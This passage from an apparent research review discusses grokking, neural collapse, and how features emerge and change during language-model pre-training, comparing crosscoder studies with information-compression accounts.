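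The accounts differ more over the role of small weights. DeMoss and colleagues argue that small weights are not enough, because their fine digits can still store a lot of detail. In an experiment by Clauw and colleagues, a network still generalised without weight decay and with the overall size of its weights held constant. Grokking therefore cannot require the weights to shrink, although holding their size constant is itself a form of regularisation.

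*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) attributes both grokking and the compression phase to neural collapse, in which the representations of each class shrink towards their average late in training and the averages spread out at equal distances from one another. For addition modulo p, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that this arrangement would need p − 1 dimensions, whereas trained networks arrange the numbers on a circle in two dimensions. The shrinking within each class may explain why a network's representations become simpler, but the network uses the circle to add.

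### Features that emerge during pre-training

Researchers have also begun to follow individual features through the training of language models. Training a separate sparse autoencoder at each stage makes this difficult, because each one learns partly different features. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for all the saved stages. As *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains, each feature has its own vector at every stage. Changes in the vector's length show whether the feature is growing or fading.

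*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* found that most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. It describes a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase, and uses attribution to connect changes in features to performance on particular tasks. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that features in Pythia changed from detecting particular tokens to detecting more general grammatical concepts, even after accuracy had levelled off.

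Conklin and colleagues consider such studies consistent with their own finding that models first expand and then compress their representations. The match is only approximate, because a model can replace features without reducing its total information about the input, I(X;T). For example, if a model replaced a detector for one common word with a detector for a whole class of nouns, I(X;T) could rise or fall. Measuring both the features and I(X;T) at the same stages of one model would show whether they change at the same time.
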